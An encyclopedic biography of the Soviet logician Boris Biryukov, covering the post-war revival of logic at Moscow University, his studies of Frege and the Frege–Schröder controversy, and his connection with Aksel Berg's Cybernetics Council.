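# Boris Biryukov: Soviet logician and philosopher of cybernetics

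## Education, war service and the return of logic to Moscow University, to the early 1950s

Boris Vladimirovich Biryukov (1922–2014, by unconfirmed reports) was a Soviet and Russian logician and philosopher. He studied the German logician Gottlob Frege, worked on the philosophy of cybernetics with the engineer-admiral Aksel Berg, and late in life wrote the history of logic in Russia. He is a different man from the engineer Boris Nikolaevich Biryukov.

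### Two suspect subjects

Both of Biryukov's main fields had spent time in official disgrace, formal logic for longer. Formal logic is the study of which conclusions follow from premises by their form alone. According to the historian of logic Bazhanov, in *Логическое сообщество в России и в СССР. Преодоление эффекта «колеи»*, converts to Marxist dialectics after 1917 identified it with "metaphysical" thinking, their word for a static habit of mind that they blamed on bourgeois society. They promoted dialectical logic, the doctrine of thinking through contradiction and development, as the logic of the proletariat, and formal logic vanished from the curriculum. V. V. Vorobyov, writing in the Russian Philosophical Society's *Логико-философские исследования* (2014), says that formal logic was officially ranked as "lower" and dialectical logic as "higher". He also mentions a political motive,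 that most of the people who had taught formal logic before the revolution were unsympathetic to Soviet power.

Mathematicians kept working on logic, but they published it as mathematics, in mathematical journals, and left philosophy out. Bazhanov calls this mimicry. It protected some first-rate work, but it also divided mathematical logicians from philosophers, and they were still divided when Biryukov attended lectures after the war.

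Biryukov and Biryukova (2006), in *О рецензии на лекцию профессора Попова по философской логике*, trace the return of logic to 1941, when the Party and government planned to reintroduce it, apparently on Stalin's initiative. The war delayed the plan. On 3 December 1946 the Party's Central Committee issued a decree, "On the Teaching of Logic and Psychology in Secondary School". Psychology caused no ideological stir, since universities already taught it, but logic did. Schools now had to teach logic in the tenth class, so universities had to train the teachers. Moscow University began offering an introductory lecture course for first-year students and a theoretical one in the second or third year.

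New posts and books followed. Bazhanov writes that the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy gained a logic section in 1947, and that departments of logic opened in Moscow and Leningrad the same year. Biryukov and Biryukova say the Moscow department opened in 1943, which fits their statement that its later acting head was teaching logic in the faculty that year. Sofya Yanovskaya did much of the organising. She had made her name in the 1930s by exposing "idealism" in mathematics, and in the 1940s she put the same energy into reviving logic.

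The quarrel with the dialecticians continued. In the summer of 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, Stalin's chief ideologist, gave the keynote speech at a public discussion of a history of Western philosophy by Georgy Aleksandrov. Philosophers then had to reorganise their teaching and research accordingly, and teachers of logic came under attack for "formalism". The Leningrad logician Sergei Povarnin, who had recently been invited back to teach, lost his post after two years. According to Bazhanov, the dispute kept flaring up until the mid-1970s, occasionally followed by reprisals, while Vorobyov says it lasted until the early 1990s. Vorobyov's best evidence for the state of logic in the early 1950s is a 1953 monograph on judgement and its kinds, which cites Stalin and the Marxist classics as the leading authorities on logic and also cites Mao Zedong.

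Cybernetics was out of favour for a shorter time. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave this name in 1948 to the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. In Soviet use it later covered much of computing too. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, describes a press campaign of the early 1950s in which journalists, philosophers and psychologists attacked cybernetics. They said it was "mechanistic" because it reduced life and society to mechanism, and "idealistic" because it dealt in immaterial things like information and put formulae in place of reality. They also said it was a plan to replace class-conscious workers with obedient machines, and that it served Western weapons makers.

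The same critics praised computers, so Soviet computer specialists presented their machines as giant calculators and avoided philosophical claims about them. Sergei Lebedev, who built the first Soviet stored-program computer, co-signed a secret report in 1952 that called comparisons between computers and brains "totally absurd". Translators replaced "memory" with "storage". In 1951 a colleague advised Lebedev to avoid the phrase "logical operations", on the grounds that reasoning was a subject for philosophers.

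Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР*, argues that Soviet philosophers did not persecute cybernetics. He works at the Institute of Philosophy, so he is defending his own profession, but he acknowledges the evidence against his view: a 1953 article in the journal *Voprosy filosofii* titled "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" and signed "Materialist", and a 1954 dictionary entry calling cybernetics a "reactionary pseudo-science". He argues that these don't amount to a campaign, because Stalin died in 1953, the leadership was fighting over the succession, and nobody was in a position to order one. He suspects that the journal's recently appointed editor, Fyodor Konstantinov, wanted to mark his arrival with a strongly ideological article. He also repeats a story that Lebedev's own deputy wrote the dictionary entry.

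That story is weak evidence, since it comes from an anonymous informant through another author, V. D. Pikhorovich, who doesn't vouch for it. The dates are a problem for the argument from Stalin's death, because Gerovitch shows that the press campaign was already growing in 1952, when the editor of an American computing handbook told readers that he had cut the "pseudo-scientific" analogies between people and machines. Krushanov's claim is better supported if it is only that philosophers weren't alone in attacking cybernetics. Gerovitch's list of attackers includes journalists and psychologists, and the computer specialists he describes were quite willing to let cybernetics take the blame.

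The hostility faded from the mid-1950s. Krushanov credits the political thaw after the Party congress of 1956, the armed forces' interest in anything useful, and the hope of running the economy scientifically. A Russian translation of Wiener's book appeared about ten years after the original, and in 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up its Cybernetics Council under Berg, where Biryukov later worked.

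### From MIFLI to the university

This account of Biryukov's education relies on his own, which takes up one paragraph of the 2006 article. He began at MIFLI, the Moscow Institute of History, Philosophy and Literature, first in the history faculty and then in philosophy. Military service and the front interrupted his studies. He doesn't say in the article where he served or with what unit, but he refers readers to his memoir, *Difficult Times of Philosophy*. Such brevity was common among the philosophy faculty's war veterans. Severikova (2015) notes in *Философы-победители*, a volume about them, that some wrote only "service in the army" on their forms, and that it is now almost impossible to find out where they fought.

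He left the army at the end of 1946, within weeks of the decree on logic, and resumed his degree at Moscow University. He was in effect returning to the faculty he had left, which had belonged to MIFLI. The university had no philosophy faculty when he began his studies. According to the faculty's history, *Философский факультет МГУ* (2011), the university re-created one on 25 December 1941, while evacuated to Ashgabat, by taking over MIFLI's and adding the philosophy department of its own history faculty.

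He rejoined in the fourth semester, so he missed the introductory logic lectures for first-year students. He prepared for the examination from Georgy Chelpanov's pre-revolutionary textbook, which had been reissued during the revival of logic, and passed. He attended the main course in 1947/48. Bazhanov lists him among the post-war logicians who studied with Yanovskaya, Valentin Asmus and Pavel Popov, but doesn't specify who studied with whom. Of the three, Biryukov himself describes only Popov's lectures. The 2006 article contains no graduation year or mention of postgraduate study.

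Popov was an unlikely person to rebuild a Soviet discipline. He was a classical philologist and literary scholar, and a close friend of the novelist Mikhail Bulgakov. Severikova records that his circle knew *The Master and Margarita* in manuscript. He suffered repression in the 1930s, when he also translated Aristotle's *On the Soul*. The university made him only acting head of the logic department, which Biryukov and Biryukova attribute to lingering distrust.

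Popov's lectures centred on abstraction, and Biryukov thought they reflected his work as a translator of Aristotle. Popov distinguished isolating abstraction, which removes every feature of a thing except one, from generalising abstraction. The first produces a concept such as "courage", which stands for a single abstract object, and the second produces a concept such as "the courageous", which covers a class of people. He then discussed the old problem of universals, namely in what sense, if any, the general exists. His treatment of universals got him into difficulty.

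### Kolmogorov reviews a lecture

Andrei Kolmogorov reviewed Popov's lecture of 12 December 1947 in four and a half carelessly typed pages. He was among the leading mathematicians of the century and had published two important papers on logic, in 1925 and 1932. Asmus kept a copy of the review, and his son later gave it to Biryukov and Biryukova. They guess that the university wanted to check the standard of its logic teaching, and that Kolmogorov worked from a stenographer's transcript. Their article therefore reconstructs the lecture from a critic's report and a student's memory nearly sixty years later, and it openly favours Popov.

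The trouble was a textbook rule. A concept has a content, the marks that make it up, and an extension, the things that fall under it, and the two vary inversely. "Bird" has more content than "animal" and covers fewer things. Kolmogorov found this "very simple and clear", and given his definition of content it nearly proves itself. He took the content of a concept to be all the marks that belong to everything under it. Suppose that every A is a B but some Bs are not As. Any mark that all the Bs have, all the As have as well, since the As are among the Bs. The As also have at least one mark in common that some Bs lack, if only that of being an A. So

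Ext(A) ⊂ Ext(B) implies Cont(B) ⊂ Cont(A),

and the wider concept is poorer in every case.

By the textbook rule, a concept loses content as it becomes more general, as in the steps from "sparrow" to "bird" to "animal". Lenin seemed to have said the opposite. In his *Philosophical Notebooks*, he had copied out and applauded Hegel's idea of a universal that embodies all the wealth of the particular and the individual. Elsewhere he wrote that an infinite sum of general concepts gives the concrete in its fullness. A lecturer in December 1947, a few months after Zhdanov's speech, could hardly tell students that Lenin was wrong, but the rule was part of the logic he had been appointed to teach.

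Popov tried to qualify the rule by sorting marks into kinds: those that narrow a genus to a species and those that merely distinguish, those that attach to species and those that attach to individuals, and those joined by "and" and those joined by "or". Even Biryukov and Biryukova could not understand some of his other kinds, such as "indirectly transitive" marks. He also borrowed an idea from the German philosopher Ernst Cassirer, that generalising discards only the definite value of a mark and keeps the mark in general form. For example, one might drop "red" but keep "has some colour". Cassirer was writing about mathematics, where a general concept can contain its special cases in the sense that they can be derived from it. Popov was no mathematician and seems to have done little more than read out the quotation. Biryukov remembered him thinking aloud at this point in a way that made it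 impossible to take notes.

Kolmogorov called this part of the lecture extremely confused and said that it ended in an empty general phrase. His own solution kept the rule. Passing from one concept to a single wider one does lose content, he argued, but knowledge grows when people build a rational *system* of general concepts, because they can then state laws that govern all the cases under them. In his clearer example, from chemistry, someone who replaces a list of the properties of particular metals with the bare concept "metal" knows less, but someone who places the metals in Mendeleev's periodic table can predict the properties of each. This also fixed the problem with the idea borrowed from Cassirer, since a mark in general form is useful only if some law lets us recover its definite value in each case.

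In his other example, "rational number" is formally poorer in content than "natural number", yet one can reverse the arithmetical operations within the system of rational numbers, a valuable property that the natural numbers lack. This doesn't break the rule, because the property belongs to the system as a whole and the rule concerns marks of the individual numbers.

Biryukov and Biryukova concede that the lecture was muddled and that some of Popov's distinctions were superfluous, but they side with him on the rule itself. Kolmogorov wanted no further qualifications to it, but adding a mark to a concept doesn't always shrink its extension, and logicians had long separated the marks that do from those that don't. For example, adding "equiangular" to "equilateral triangle" adds a mark but leaves exactly the same triangles. This counterexample works if content means the marks that someone has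 put into the concept. It fails on Kolmogorov's definition, because all equilateral triangles are equiangular and so "equiangular" was in the content from the start. The two men were to some extent talking about different things, since Popov cared about what a thinker grasps in a concept and Kolmogorov about what holds of the objects under it.

They also object to the number example, because each step from natural numbers to integers to rationals redefines the concepts. The chain therefore doesn't simply widen one extension, and treating it as if it did breaks the law of identity. (A rational number is usually constructed as a class of pairs of integers, so the rational 2 is strictly a new object.) The rule holds again if one starts from the rationals and redefines the narrower concepts inside them. The objection is technically fair, but it does little to weaken Kolmogorov's main point, which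 the periodic table supports without any redefinition.

Their last objection is the strongest. Kolmogorov's solution fits, with some strain, Lenin's remark about the sum of general concepts. But it does not account for the universal that holds all the wealth of the individual, because no science, including mathematics, has laws that capture everything about each individual case. They conclude that the empty phrase was Lenin's, and in 1947 neither the lecturer nor the reviewer could say so.

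Kolmogorov was less critical of the rest of the lecture, where Popov introduced classes with the signs for inclusion, intersection and union. But Kolmogorov asked what the signs were for if Popov wasn't going to use them to interpret the syllogism, and Biryukov confirms that Popov never did so in the 1940s. Popov knew little mathematical logic then, although he was already recommending a book by the Polish logician Alfred Tarski that was just going to press in Russian.

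Kolmogorov thought one remark in this part was deep but badly explained. Popov had said that "not-A" can't count as a class, to be joined with A into a class of all things. In his lectures, Popov liked to illustrate the oddities of negation with Pushkin's comment after his wedding that if he was not happy, he was not unhappy either, which shows that "not unhappy" does not mean "happy". Kolmogorov had reason to take the remark seriously, because in his 1932 paper he had interpreted the formulas of intuitionistic logic, which rejects the law of excluded middle, as problems to solve. On that reading, "not-p" means that supposing p solved leads to a contradiction, and excluded middle requires a general method that, for any problem, either solves it or derives such a contradiction. Nothing guarantees that such a method exists.

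The difficulty is different for classes, because what counts as "not a bird" depends on whether one is talking about animals, physical things or everything. Kolmogorov suggested treating the "class of things under consideration" as fixed from the start of any formal argument. Biryukov and Biryukova complain that he traced the whole difficulty to the limits within which formal logic applies, but gave no hint of how to resolve it. Biryukov had a personal interest in this question, having written a book on Frege and Ernst Schröder's disagreement over it.

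## Research on Frege and the domain of logic, 1950s and 1960s

Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), a mathematician at the University of Jena, had deliberately not used the fixed class of things that Kolmogorov recommended. He built a logical system in which he hoped to prove the truths of arithmetic from logic alone, and its general statements applied to every object. Biryukov began publishing on Frege in 1959. In 1963 he published a short book on whether the domain of logic, the collection of things its statements are about, can include every object.

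Biryukov's publications from these years are easier to trace than his career. The dates and subjects of his two research degrees, candidate of sciences (roughly a PhD) and doctor of sciences (a higher degree that professors usually needed), are unconfirmed, as are his supervisor and any posts he held at Moscow University or the Institute of Philosophy before 1970. In *The Theory of Sense of Gottlob Frege*, he thanks Yanovskaya for her advice and for prompting him to study the history of the concept of sense, but she may not have been his formal supervisor. The university's press published his first paper on Frege, and the Institute of Philosophy prepared the volume that contains the second, but this doesn't show that he worked at either institution.

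### Why a Soviet logician studied Frege

The 1959 paper, "On Frege's Works on Philosophical Problems of Mathematics", appeared in a collection with a print run of 8,000. The paper on sense appeared in *Применение логики в науке и технике* (*The Application of Logic in Science and Technology*), no earlier than 1960, since it cites an encyclopedia volume of that year. Biryukov wrote the encyclopedia entries it cites, on the interchangeability of expressions and on words used as names of themselves.

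The second paper appeared in a volume mostly about relay circuits, linguistics and scientific method, which opens with a lecture Yanovskaya gave to specialists in relay devices in October 1957. She told them that by the end of the nineteenth century mathematicians had used set theory to reduce the foundations of analysis to the arithmetic of whole numbers, and thought the remaining work was easy. Frege took that work seriously, but none of them saw why he needed such elaborate methods for such simple things until contradictions turned up in set theory itself. Attempts to resolve the contradictions produced much of modern mathematical logic. Logicians also had to define an algorithm exactly before they could prove that some problems have no algorithm, and the theory of automatic machines used the same definitions. Engineers could therefore have a practical interest in work that Frege had helped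 to start.

Biryukov cited machine translation as a reason to study Frege's theory of sense. Frege had described sense as what stays the same when an expression is translated into another language, and ordinary grammars had proved too imprecise for translation algorithms. Biryukov expected practical work on translation to bring final clarity to the theory of sense. P. V. Tavanets, the volume's chief editor, and G. I. Ruzavin also gave such research ideological cover by calling systematic study of the history of logic a fundamental task for Marxist logicians, and they listed Biryukov's paper among recent examples.

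### Sense and reference

Frege introduced his distinction between sense and reference in 1892 to solve a puzzle about identity. "The Morning Star is the Morning Star" is trivial, while "The Morning Star is the Evening Star" expresses an astronomical discovery, even though both names stand for Venus. If an identity statement were only about the object, both sentences would mean that Venus is Venus. If it were only about the names, the second would express an arbitrary convention about what to call the planet. Frege therefore distinguished a name's reference, the object it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that object. The two names have the same reference but different senses. Biryukov explains sense as the information about an object that a name contains, a reading he takes partly from the American logician Alonzo Church.

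V. K. Finn, who wrote the commentary to the Russian edition of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, had stated that Frege thought sense in ordinary language was subjective. Biryukov corrects him with Frege's analogy of a telescope pointed at the Moon. The Moon corresponds to the reference, the image inside the telescope to the sense, and the image on the observer's retina to the private idea. The image in the telescope shows the Moon from only one side, but any number of observers can use it.

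Frege then treated whole sentences as names. He held that a complex name keeps its reference if we replace part of it with another name for the same object. If we replace "the Morning Star" with "the Evening Star" in "The Morning Star gets its light from the Sun", the thought changes, because someone ignorant of astronomy could accept one sentence and reject the other. Frege therefore took the thought to be the sentence's sense, not its reference. The substitution doesn't change whether the sentence is true, and he concluded that every true sentence refers to one abstract object, the True, and every false one to another, the False.

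Reported speech seems to break the rule. George IV once asked whether Walter Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Scott was the author, but replacing "the author of *Waverley*" with "Scott" turns a true report into a presumably false one, that the king asked whether Scott was Scott. Frege answered that words in reported speech refer to their ordinary sense. There, we may replace "the author of *Waverley*" only with an expression that has the same sense, such as "the person who wrote *Waverley*", so the rule still holds.

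Frege's calculus was extensional, meaning that it treated two properties as interchangeable whenever exactly the same things have them. Reported speech is a counterexample in ordinary language. Biryukov thought Frege turned senses into a kind of object so that he could apply his extensional rule there too, without building a separate logic of meaning. But Biryukov also noted that Frege gave no test for when two expressions have the same sense. Frege's rule therefore permits the substitution of synonyms in reported speech but relies on native speakers' intuition to identify them.

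### What Biryukov meant by "metaphysical"

Biryukov admired Frege but called him a metaphysician, which in Soviet Marxism meant someone who takes the world to be made of fixed and separate things. Some of his criticisms on this ground are weak. For example, he writes that modern science and mathematical logic have shown that not every object can be considered identical with itself, then says that the question lies outside his article. A later note makes the more defensible claim that the ability to tell any two objects apart is an idealisation, since real things change and blend into one another.

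Biryukov's criticism of Frege's treatment of "if" has more logical substance. Frege discussed the sentence "If the sun has already risen, the sky is overcast". On his account it is false only when the sun is up and the sky is clear, and any suggested connection between the sunrise and the clouds is "colouring", outside logic. Biryukov accepts that this kind of conditional is enough for mathematical proofs, where the main requirement is never to pass from truth to falsehood. But he objects that people normally use "if" to express that one thing follows from the content of another, and that Frege missed the problem of formalising this. C. I. Lewis and Wilhelm Ackermann later built calculi for it. The objection seems right about everyday reasoning but a little unfair to Frege, who had noticed the suggested connection and set it aside, and whose calculus was for arithmetic.

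Biryukov traced these faults to a belief that the laws of logic are the same everywhere and for every thinking being, so that one finished system could serve all languages. He thought instead that logicians build one calculus after another. Each formalises knowledge of a particular area of reality and leaves an unclear remainder, part of which a later system may capture. He supported this view with Engels on the endless approach of knowledge to its object and Lenin on relative truth. Both were standard authorities, but he used them in an unusual way, to conclude that logicians should construct more formal systems, while many dialecticians ranked formal logic below dialectical logic.

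A universal domain of objects is hard to reconcile with that view. In Frege's system, each property is a function that returns "true" or "false" for any object at all, and Biryukov already writes in a footnote to the paper that this feature made the system contradictory.

### The Frege–Schröder controversy

He turned the footnote into a book, *Крушение метафизической концепции универсальности предметной области в логике* (*The Collapse of the Metaphysical Conception of the Universality of the Domain of Objects in Logic*). The Moscow publisher Vysshaya Shkola published the 75-page first edition in 1963, according to a review in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* (Angelelli 1970). KomKniga published the second edition in 2005, with 136 pages and the subtitle "The Frege–Schröder Controversy".

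Ernst Schröder was a German algebraist who developed George Boole's algebra of classes. In that algebra, 0 stands for the empty class and 1 for the class of everything under discussion. In the first volume of his lectures on the algebra of logic (1890), Schröder asked whether 1 could include everything thinkable, classes among the rest. He argued that it could not:

1. The empty class 0 is a subclass of every class.
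2. Suppose that 1 includes everything, classes too. Then we can form the class K of all things that are equal to 1. It has exactly one member, 1 itself.
3. By the first step, 0 is a subclass of K.
4. So 0 is one of the things that are equal to 1, and 0 = 1.

This would ruin the algebra. Every class A satisfies 0 ⊆ A ⊆ 1, where ⊆ means "is a subclass of", so if 0 and 1 were equal, all classes would be the same. Schröder therefore restricted the domain so that its individuals include no class with members from that same domain. Classes of those individuals can form a second domain with its own 0 and 1, classes of these a third, and so on. K then belongs to a higher level than the original 0, which blocks the derivation.

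In 1895, Frege rejected the fourth step in a critical article on Schröder's lectures. The class 0 is a subclass of K (0 ⊆ K) if every member of 0 is also a member of K, which is true because 0 has no members. But 0 is a *member* of K (0 ∈ K) only if 0 equals 1, which is false. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as the class of whales is a subclass of the mammals but is not itself a mammal.

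Schröder's argument was less careless than this suggests. He used one sign for both relations and didn't separate an individual from the class that has it as its only member, so his notation could not mark the difference. His restriction protected the algebra from a real defect. Frege's distinction removed that defect, so Schröder's reason for the restriction no longer applied.

The two men also expected different things from logic. Gorbatov's *Между Calculus Ratiocinator и Characteristica Universalis* examines them while comparing logic as a language with logic as a calculus. Someone who uses a calculus can choose a new domain for each application, but a universal language for science has no obvious place for such a choice, because anything left out of the domain is still something to talk about.

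Frege's victory lasted seven years, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 about a contradiction in his system. The system treated the extension of a concept as an object, and under one of its laws, two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same objects fall under both. To derive the contradiction in Frege's terms, let F be the concept "extension of some concept under which it does not itself fall", and let r be the extension of F.

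Suppose that r falls under F. Then r is the extension of some concept G under which r doesn't fall. But F and G both have r as their extension, so by the law the same objects fall under both, and r doesn't fall under F either. This contradicts the supposition, so r doesn't fall under F. But then r is the extension of a concept under which it doesn't fall, namely F, and therefore r falls under F.

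This argument does not confuse members with subclasses. Frege was right about Schröder's mistake but wrong to think that correcting it made an unrestricted domain safe. Biryukov judged in his title that the idea of a universal domain had collapsed. He had already blamed that idea for Russell's contradiction in the footnote in his earlier paper.

That diagnosis needs refinement, because shrinking the domain would not have saved Frege's law. In a domain of three objects, there are eight ways to choose which objects fall under a concept. The law therefore requires eight different extensions, but only three objects are available to serve as extensions. In general, n objects give 2ⁿ concepts, which is always more than n. The problem comes from counting the extensions of concepts among the objects to which those concepts apply. Schröder's levels prevent this, as does the theory of types that Russell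 later developed. Biryukov was right to the extent that a domain containing everything must include these extensions if every concept has one.

In 1908 Ernst Zermelo avoided Russell's contradiction another way, by giving up the assumption that every condition determines a set while keeping general statements about all sets. His axioms imply that no set contains everything. Russell's contradiction therefore rules out a universal class of the kind Frege's system allowed, but it would take a further argument to show that nobody can speak about everything at once, and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can.

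### Readers at home and abroad

In the same year as the book, Biryukov (1963) published *Symposium "Logic of Scientific Investigation"*, a two-page report on that meeting, in *Uspekhi Matematicheskikh Nauk*, one of the main Soviet mathematical journals. It appeared under the heading of mathematical events in the USSR and abroad. A philosopher's report in a mathematical journal is a small sign that mathematical logicians and philosophers were on better terms.

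D. Reidel published the two papers on Frege in the West a year later as *Two Soviet Studies on Frege* (Dordrecht, 1964), part of a series on Soviet philosophy from the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. Ignacio Angelelli, who later reviewed the 1963 book, translated and edited the papers, corrected some of the quotations from Frege, and added glossaries of logical terms. In his introduction, he disputed some of Biryukov's critical labels, including "objective idealist" (roughly, a Platonist) and "metaphysical materialist". Biryukov's points about synonyms and "if" don't depend on either label.

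Reviews of the volume appeared over the next ten years. A notice in Argentina praised the seriousness of the translation and editing, and recommended the book for learning how communist thinkers approached problems of common interest. Simpson (1967), in *R.V. Birjukov, Two Soviet Studies on Frege*, reviewed it over six pages in the first issue of the Mexican journal *Crítica*, with Biryukov's first initial wrong in the heading. A 1974 review covered Angelelli's introduction and both papers.

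## Work with Aksel Berg in the Cybernetics Council, 1959 to the mid-1980s

The Academy of Sciences founded the Cybernetics Council in 1959, the year of Biryukov's first paper on Frege. He later worked there with Aksel Berg, but the year he joined and the posts he held are unconfirmed. Far more evidence survives about Berg and the Council, including evidence of what Berg wanted from logic.

Much of this account comes from Semenov, Vardanyan and colleagues (2020), *Наследие А. И. Берга в кибернетике и образовании*. Semenov directs the institute now named after Berg, and he and Vardanyan both worked at the Council. They are precise about dates and decrees, and they admire Berg almost without reservation.

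### An admiral's route to cybernetics

Berg (1893–1979), a general's son from Orenburg, served on submarines in the First World War and later commanded one. Illness ended his submarine service in 1922. He turned to naval radio, wrote the country's first textbook on the general theory of radio engineering, and by 1937 headed the navy's research institute for communications and remote control. In December of that year the authorities arrested him for "wrecking", the usual charge of deliberate sabotage. He spent two and a half years in prison before they cleared him in May 1940 and restored his rank. He led Soviet radar work during the war, became a full member of the Academy in 1946, and served as deputy minister of defence from 1953 to 1957.

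Berg took up cybernetics while running a secret radar institute. In 1952, while the press campaign against the subject was growing, he announced a series of lectures there on cybernetics as the science of the most general laws of control, and he later organised a seminar. A closed military institute was presumably a safer place for this than a university. The episode fits Krushanov's view that military interest helped rehabilitate cybernetics, though it also suggests that this interest began well before the thaw. Berg also fought to get Wiener's book published in Russian. It came out in 1958, and he regretted not managing it sooner.

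### What Berg asked the Academy for

On 12 January 1959 the Academy's Presidium, its governing body, set up a commission under Berg to draft a long-term plan for cybernetics. His deputy was the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. The other members included Leonid Kantorovich, who had applied mathematics to economic planning, and two philologists, but no philosopher. Semenov and colleagues note that the members disagreed about cybernetics and did not easily agree on a plan. On 10 April Berg presented his case to the Presidium, which founded the Council by decree.

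In his report Berg admitted that cybernetics had no generally accepted definition. He credited the word to the French physicist André-Marie Ampère, which gave the subject a longer history than Wiener's book did. He defined cybernetics as the science of purposeful control of developing processes, which involved collecting, processing and transmitting information to improve control and so reach a set goal. This definition was broad enough to cover a factory, a hospital or a school, and Berg concluded that every division of the Academy should work on cybernetic problems, with physics and mathematics in the lead, and that the whole field should have a permanent council.

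He also insisted that automation would not displace people. Machines could take over "a larger or smaller part" of the operations people normally perform, but the person in charge would still be needed and would control fast, complicated processes more effectively. This answered the old accusation that cybernetics was a scheme for replacing workers with obedient machines, but it left open how far automation could go.

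Berg was harsh about philosophers. He told the Presidium that some of them had held back electronic computing a few years earlier on the pretext that somebody was claiming mathematical machines could think. He thought officials who now dismissed cybernetics as a bourgeois invention were doing comparable damage.

The charge against the philosophers is probably too strong. The critics Gerovitch describes attacked cybernetics while praising computers, and his evidence shows more clearly that the campaign changed how specialists talked about their machines than that it delayed building them. Berg was asking for a new institution, so he had a reason to make the harm from resistance sound serious. By treating the worry about thinking machines as a pretext, he also avoided saying whether machines could think.

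### A council with the standing of an institute

The first members came mostly from mathematics, engineering, biology and medicine. They also included Andrei Markov, a mathematician who worked on the theory of algorithms, and the psychologist Sergei Rubinstein. The Council began with seven sections:

- mathematics, under Sergei Yablonsky
- biology, under Lyapunov
- medicine, under Vasily Parin
- linguistics, under Vyacheslav Ivanov
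- economics, under Vasily Nemchinov
- transport, under I. Ya. Aksenov
- reliability, under Nikolai Bruevich

The council at first had no separate section for philosophy and logic. Semenov and colleagues do not name Biryukov among the founding members, but their list is partial.

At first Berg and three assistants ran the Council without pay. He wanted it to have the status of a research organisation, which required three official decisions. The Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a decree in April 1961, the Academy's Presidium followed in September, and in April 1962 the state committee that coordinated research agreed to an independent institution with the rights of an institute. Even then the Council had only three paid staff. One of them, the philologist Susanna Maschan, remained its scientific secretary until 1992.

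An institute with three employees could not do much research itself, so it worked largely through people who had jobs elsewhere, such as Viktor Glushkov, a member of the Ukrainian academy. A scholar could therefore take part in the Council's work without drawing a salary from it, which is one reason Biryukov's connection with the Council isn't enough to establish where he was employed.

By 1970 the Council's plan for cybernetics listed more than 500 topics, and by the end of the decade the Council had sixteen sections. In 1961 Berg founded and began editing *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, a series of collections that ran until 1980. The Council also published up to twelve volumes a year of another series, *Problems of Cybernetics* (*Voprosy kibernetiki*). In 1970 the World Organisation of Systems and Cybernetics invited Berg to become a vice-chairman. The British cybernetician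 W. Ross Ashby became its chairman, and his compatriot Stafford Beer became another vice-chairman.

### Machines, logic and the overworked teacher

Berg had high hopes for cybernetics outside engineering. In 1963 he wrote that cybernetic devices were already planning production, calculating wages, translating languages, deciphering ancient texts and playing chess. Semenov and colleagues concede that this was premature but add that he turned out to be right.

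In the same text, Berg said that cybernetics was beginning to supply methods to the sciences that study the mind, in which he included education, psychology, psychiatry and the theory of knowledge. He expected these methods to help make them as rigorous as physics and mathematics. Logicians could be useful here because, before a computer of that period could carry out a procedure, someone had to formalise it, that is, rewrite it as symbols and explicit rules that could be applied without reference to their meaning. Berg accordingly listed mathematical logic among the subjects on which the study of teaching had to rest, along with electronics, information theory and engineering psychology.

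Teaching was his favourite case, and he supported programmed learning, in which a student works through material in small steps and has to show they understand each one before going on. He argued that a teacher with dozens of pupils has to aim at an average pupil, so some are always behind and others always ahead. Teaching each pupil separately would be ideal, but it requires constant checks on what each has learned, and no teacher has time to check a whole class every day. A machine could do the checking and present the same material to hundreds of students in different ways, depending on their responses.

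Berg thought this would raise the teacher's standing. Relieved of monotonous work, teachers would find out why particular students were falling behind, study the psychology of learning and prepare individual programmes. He called the teacher of the future the "master of the machines".

In 1964 he became head of a council on programmed learning at the ministry of higher education, and two years later he took part in the first national conference on the subject. He rudely summed up the existing methods as "chalk, board, rag". At a 1971 conference he rejected the fashionable complaint that people had too much information. He said that overload occurred where people didn't use modern means of handling information, and that in many fields the real problem was a shortage. A lecturer, for example, knew very little about what each student had taken in during a class.

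The argument is right about the obstacle teachers faced. A teacher who can't check every student's progress can't adapt to it, and a machine that checks hundreds of answers does solve that problem. The argument is weaker on what the checks would measure, because a student can give the expected answer without understanding it. The benefits he promised also conflict somewhat. He expected programmed learning to free teachers for individual work, but also to let the same number of teachers handle more students, which would use up some of the time saved.

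Berg's division of labour resembles the view Biryukov had drawn from Frege, that every logical calculus leaves an unclear remainder. If a machine can do only what someone has formalised, the remainder is left to people, and the boundary between their work and the machine's moves whenever logicians extend their systems. It is unconfirmed whether Biryukov took this easy step from calculi to machines, or what he thought about whether a machine could think.

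### Biryukov's books and the tribute to Berg

Biryukov's best-documented book on machines is *Mašina i tvorčestvo* (*Machine and Creativity: Results, Problems, Prospects*), which he wrote with I. B. Gutchin for the Moscow publisher Radio i Svyaz (Radio and Communications) in 1982. One library catalogue gives the first author's initials as "V.V" instead of "B.V.", so the attribution is slightly uncertain. The most likely explanation is that someone confused the two alphabets, since the Cyrillic letter for V looks exactly like a Latin B.

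Three earlier titles linked to his name are unconfirmed: *Cybernetics in the Humanities* (1973, with E. S. Geller), *Cybernetics and the Methodology of Science* (1974), and *The Heat of Cold Numbers and the Pathos of Dispassionate Logic* (1977, with V. N. Trostnikov).

Berg chaired the Council until he died in 1979. In 1983 Biryukov and the radio engineer V. I. Siforov marked the ninetieth anniversary of Berg's birth with a four-page article in *Problemy Peredachi Informatsii* (*Problems of Information Transmission*). Math-Net.Ru, a database of mainly mathematical journals, lists only this article and the 1963 symposium report on Biryukov's author page. The journal was an unusual place for a historian of logic to publish, and the joint byline suggests that Berg's engineering colleagues accepted Biryukov as someone who could speak about him, though it doesn't establish what post Biryukov held.

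In 1983 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, helped persuade the country's leaders to speed up work on computing, and the Academy created a department of informatics, computing and automation under him. Parts of the Council became separate institutes, starting that year with the Institute for Problems of Cybernetics. Two more followed in 1986, one for automated design and one for software systems.

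## From the late 1980s to the 2010s: historian of Russian logic

Biryukov was over sixty by the time parts of the Cybernetics Council became separate institutes. His best-documented later work is a series of papers on the history of logic, several about people he had known. His posts after 1991 and the date of his death are unconfirmed, as is a reported seat on the editorial board of the Academy's book series on informatics.

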